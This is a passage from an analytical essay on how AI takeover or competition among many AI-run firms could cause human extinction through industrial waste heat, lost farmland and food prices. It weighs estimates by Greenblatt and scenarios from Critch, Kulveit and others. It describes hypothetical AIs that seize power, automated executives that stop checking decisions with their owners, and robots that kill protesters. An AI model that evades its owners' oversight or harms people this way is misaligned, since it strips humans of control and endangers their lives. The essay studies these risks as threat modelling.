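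Yudkowsky also argues that if Arnault gave $77 at random to one thing after another, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts. There are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing. An AI that was generous at random would be just as unlikely to choose Earth.

Some readers objected that people would not be asking for a gift, because they already have the Earth and its sunlight. An AI might also never think about many of the causes it could support, but if it expanded on Earth it could hardly overlook people, because it would have to plan around their cities and farms. That makes the AI less likely to neglect people, but it doesn't give it a reason to choose in their favour.

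The AI could wait decades after its expansion began to decide whether to leave a gap in its swarm. But it would have to limit heat on Earth after only five or six doublings, which is within six months on the fast path. If it had not decided by then that people were worth a delay, it might be too late to save most of them.

### How Greenblatt reaches 15%

Greenblatt calls the notes behind his 15% estimate of extinction from industrial expansion after a takeover low-effort, and the subject very speculative, but he does give most of his steps:

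1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, because of impatience, a race between AIs or a failure to act on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people are protected.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%.
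4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little more.

This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance, by his estimate, that it kills everyone. Counting smaller disasters as well, he expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

He does not explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. If industry kept growing on Earth without protecting people, it would go from killing most people to killing everyone within two or three doublings, so most of the 25% should end in extinction. His lower figure makes more sense if it includes cases where growth on Earth stops in time, or where the AIs save a small number of people in shelters.

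He estimates that industrial expansion is the most likely cause of extinction. He gives a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want people dead, and a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if industrial expansion does not. Overall, after a takeover, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

The 85% in Greenblatt's first step affects the result most, and no data supports it. The reader who gave the example about stars followed the same general argument but could not put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" above 10–15%. If that figure replaces the 85% and the rest of Greenblatt's method stays the same, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity rises from 25% to about 80%. If the same proportion of those cases ends in extinction, the chance that it kills everyone rises from 15% to nearly 50% (own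 estimates).

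## Could this happen among many competing AIs with no takeover?

Industry could kill everyone without any AI seizing power if many firms, states and AI systems kept building. Competition would make this harder to stop, because anyone who held back would fall behind rivals and barely slow the planet's heating.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. In the first version, rival technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and events unfold as follows:

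1. Companies that automate their decisions make deals faster, and the rest have to copy them or fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another. With robot-run manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
3. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
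4. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need to follow what is going on.
5. People finally agree that the companies endanger them. By then the companies' sites are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs.
6. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, gradually run out.

In this scenario, by the time people agree that they should stop the companies, they no longer have the power to do it. Once automated firms supply most food and electricity, shutting them down could kill many of the people the shutdown was meant to save. Courts are little help before then, because under American competition law they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

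Critch also considers a scenario in which governments try harder and demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments could achieve it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

In the fastest version, factories build other factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so their number doubles about every nine hours (own estimate). That is far faster than anything in Binder's calculations. Three AI-run organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth between them, and each then fills its own sector as quickly as it can. Their agreement does not limit heat, which crosses the borders.

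The loss of oxygen is the least plausible part of these stories, because industry would overheat the Earth long before it removed a dangerous amount of it. The loss of farmland doesn't require such an implausible assumption.

Critch's main point is that the outcome doesn't depend on which company does what. He compares the companies to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down or reforming one company would leave the pressure on the others unchanged.

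Christiano objected that shareholders don't want to die, so companies whose AIs did what shareholders wanted would not behave like this. Critch answered that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking decisions with it because the checks slowed the company. Each board might drop its own checks even while wishing that the others would keep theirs. Christiano replied that an AI that drifts so far from its owners' wishes is misaligned, and that making AIs do what their owners want would remove most of the danger.

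The disagreement affects what people should work on. Christiano would improve the AIs, while Critch would put more effort into helping companies and countries bargain. Christiano's objection is strong against scenarios where nobody sees the danger, because AIs that served their owners well would warn them. It is weaker if the owners understand the danger but still cannot trust their rivals to stop. In 2021 Critch put the chance of extinction through such a race this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most, though he did not derive either number from a model.

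### Robots with votes

In the scenario that Critch and Tsimerman call "unintentional omnicide", politics leads to a similar end. AI handles most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common in 2027. People grow fond of their robots, and by 2029 some countries give robots legal rights. AI advisers to politicians are so capable that some countries later let AIs stand for election.

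In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost every job better than people. They become the main producers and buyers of goods, and they outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most starve within a few years after farming ends.

In this scenario, people lose control when robots outnumber them as voters and customers, before the food supply starts to shrink. Every step up to that point could look like progress, and many people would see the robots' legal rights as a moral advance.

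The order of events in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario doesn't depend on its dates, which are already unrealistic. They imagine that robots make up about 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027. A city of ten million would then have about 200,000 of them, 12 times the number of humanoid robots the world made in 2025 (own estimate).

Some of the deaths in this scenario are deliberate, since the machines kill violent protesters "as pests", but the starvation is a side effect.

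### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence without robots gaining any rights. The paper argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well because both depend on people. About 60% of American output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so most firms make their money by selling people what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse an order.

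If AI did this work better and more cheaply, each of these ties would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its people even less, since AI could also staff its offices and its army.

The state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depended on the state for their whole income would have little power over it, and that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

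In this account, people lose control gradually. A reasonable test of whether they still have it is whether a strike, a boycott or a refusal to serve would hurt those in power. People could fail that test while they still had votes and high incomes, because their incomes might rise for years as their share of the economy shrank.

Kulveit and colleagues say that this could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive takes substantial resources and the loss of influence would be global and permanent. They do not estimate how likely that is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is fair to question, because a society in which most people had lost their incomes might suffer riots, bank failures or wars that stopped progress for a while.

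### One more power plant

A simple model shows why no firm may want to be the first to stop building. Suppose ten firms own equal shares of the world's industry. Each new power plant earns its owner $1 billion and does $5 billion of damage, which falls equally on all ten firms. The owner gains $1 billion and bears only $0.5 billion of the damage, so it builds. But if all ten firms build a plant, each gains $1 billion and suffers $5 billion of damage, leaving it $4 billion worse off.

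More generally, with *N* equal firms, a plant that brings its owner a benefit *b* and does total damage *h* is worth building for its owner whenever

b > h/N

With 100 firms, the damage could be almost 100 times the benefit and each firm would still build.

Firms run by AI might suffer no damage, since many machines tolerate heat that kills people. If such a firm also had no human workers or customers, people's deaths would not reduce its profits. It would then build any plant that benefited it, however much harm the plant did.

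Each plant would also seem harmless. One that added a billion watts of heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.5 millionths of a degree Celsius, so 12 °C of warming would take about eight million such plants (own estimates, using the IPCC's climate sensitivity).

One builder stopping alone would hardly help people. If one of ten equal builders stopped growing and the other nine continued, total heat would reach any given level only about 0.15 of a doubling time later, which is eight weeks on the middle path and less than five days on the fast path (own estimates). If there were only two builders, one could delay the heat by a full doubling time by stopping, but that is only a month on the fast path.

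The builder that stopped would meanwhile shrink compared with its rivals. If industry doubles in a time *T*, a builder that waits for a time *w* while an equal rival keeps growing ends up at

2^(−w/T)

of the rival's size. The table gives some results.

| Doubling time | After waiting 1 month | After waiting 6.6 months | After waiting 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 99.8% of the rival's size | 99% | 98% |
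| 1 year | 94% | 68% | 50% |
| 1 month | 50% | 1% | 0.02% |

These figures support Christiano's view that speed matters far more in a conflict than to the AIs as a group. A single AI that waited 6.6 months would lose only about one part in nine billion of the galaxies within reach. But if two equal AIs were doubling their industry every month and only one paused for 6.6 months, its share of all industry would fall from half to 1%.

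A small power can sometimes deter a much larger one, though. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of the United States', but its nuclear weapons still deter an attack. If AIs could defend themselves with similarly few resources, a smaller one could survive and would have less reason to hurry.

A builder could also protect people without stopping. Suppose it spends a share *c* of its investment on protection while its rivals spend nothing. By the time the rivals have grown *G*-fold, it will be G^(−c) times their size. After a thousandfold expansion, a builder that spent 1% would be only 7% smaller than its rivals, while one that spent 10% would be half their size (own estimates). Christiano similarly argued to Critch that protecting people takes so little that firms doing so would lose ground very slowly.

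His argument works best for food and shelter. Providing sealed habitats for everyone might delay one builder by 0.15 of a doubling and leave it about 10% smaller than a rival that did not help (own estimate). Keeping the Earth itself habitable would require every builder to limit its heat, which no single builder could achieve alone. Without an agreement to do so, a race might leave people alive in shelters on an uninhabitable Earth.

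### Losing land and food through prices

A series of legal sales could leave people without what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is richer than ever. Entertainment and medical advice might still be almost free, because they require little land.

Solar developers already outbid farmers for land in some places. In the United States, they often pay about $1,000 a year to rent an acre, roughly six times the average rent for cropland. They take only a little farmland because demand for electricity is limited and panels are expensive. An AI industry could remove both limits by using all the power it could get and having robots make the panels.

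A hectare of solar panels produces about 900,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $36,000 at four cents each. If the panels became almost free, industry could pay nearly that much in rent for the land. A person needs the harvest from about a tenth of a hectare, so a farmer would have to charge each person about $3,600 a year for food just to match that rent (own estimates). About half of the world's people now live on less than that. Electricity would probably get cheaper as panels spread, but land would stay expensive as long as industry had a profitable use for it.

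Water and power could also shift from food production to AI. A farm that owns the right to pump from a river can sell it to a data centre, and a fertiliser plant can close because its gas is worth more to a power station. Each owner may be better off for selling, but people who own nothing useful to the machines and can no longer earn a living from their work would go hungry.

Famines have happened this way before. About three million people died in Bengal in 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. A wartime boom in Calcutta had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Some scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen estimated, but high prices still affected who starved.

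Governments could prevent this kind of famine with a very small tax. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a tax of 0.1% would raise as much as the whole world now produces (own estimate). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from meeting people's needs after AI had spread. Governments could also ban building on farmland, as many already do in part.

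Neither measure would stop the heat, and no one can pay to cool the planet while everyone else keeps building. But people with enough money can buy food or a place in a shelter, so price rises are more likely to kill the poor than to kill everyone, unless industry also keeps growing until it is deadly to be outdoors.

### Would people fight back?

In a reply to Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after an AI takeover, John Clark Levin doubts that people would passively let industry kill them. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore expects the death toll to be very low or nearly total, and gives only an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of humanity.

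Levin also argues that societies hold up under attack until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly. For example, hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of beds. He compares the possible outcomes to those of plane crashes, since about half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board.

The comparison suits a sudden disaster better than a slow one. A plane crash is over in seconds, but a famine lasts months or years and usually kills only part of the population. Rapid growth would be more like the crash, because only two or three doublings separate mass death from extinction.

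Resistance also needs a target. A single AI that had seized power would be an obvious one, but in Critch's stories people would have to attack the companies that fed them. Landowners and shareholders might be growing richer and not want to join in. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to weaken opposition well before people are desperate.

Levin is probably right that people would not just watch as the seas heated up. Their best chance to stop it would come early, while industry still needed human workers and governments still had stronger armies than any company. If they waited until machines could defend and repair themselves, a revolt could lead to deliberate killing. Extinction would then not be purely a side effect, though industry's growth would have caused the conflict.

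### Could rivals agree on limits?

A tax could correct the incentive to build. If each of the ten firms had to pay $5 billion for the damage its plant did, none of them would build one. Governments could instead sell permits to release heat, with the total fixed at the 10^15 W cap. Either rule would work on an AI that cared nothing for people, as long as someone could make the AI pay.

AIs might also support such rules out of self-interest. Stable property rights let rivals trade and invest without constant war, and an AI that helped rob people might fear being robbed next. But powerful groups have often respected one another's property while taking other people's. European settlers in North America used courts and land titles among themselves while they drove Native Americans off their land. Stable rules also would not protect people from losing their food through legal sales.

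The best precedent for a worldwide limit is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Every country has since joined, and the world has stopped making almost all of the chemicals the treaty covers. A few companies made most of those chemicals and could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in each country's interest.

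Climate policy has done much worse. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Almost every business and household burns fuel, substitutes were expensive for decades, and countries that do little still get most of the benefits of other countries' cuts.

A few very large builders might produce most of the heat from AI industry, as with the ozone chemicals, and they could hardly hide plants of that size from satellites. They could build in space instead. If industry could double nearly as fast there as on Earth, builders would find it easy to accept a limit on industry on Earth. If it doubled much more slowly in space, each builder would have a strong reason to cheat, and the problem would be more like climate policy.

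Industry could grow too fast for even a treaty as good as the ozone agreement to control. That agreement took effect in January 1989, about 44 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. In that time, industry on the middle path would grow almost 13-fold. On the fast path, its energy use would grow from today's level to the whole output of the Sun (own estimates). AIs could negotiate faster than diplomats, but people would probably need to have the rules in place before such growth began.

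Limits in one place can also push construction elsewhere. From 2021 Ireland largely stopped approving new grid connections for data centres around Dublin, where they were straining the power supply, but data centres' electricity use worldwide kept growing.

AI developers already face a version of this problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that no company or country can easily slow down alone and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

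Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could make every company comply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that no such law existed eleven weeks after he first called for a slower pace. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as a way for big companies to burden smaller competitors with rules.

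These pauses were in training AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about factories and power plants. They suggest that companies will accept some loss for safety while the loss is small. A builder that waited six weeks would be 8% smaller than an equal rival if industry doubled every year, but more than 60% smaller if it doubled every month (own estimates).
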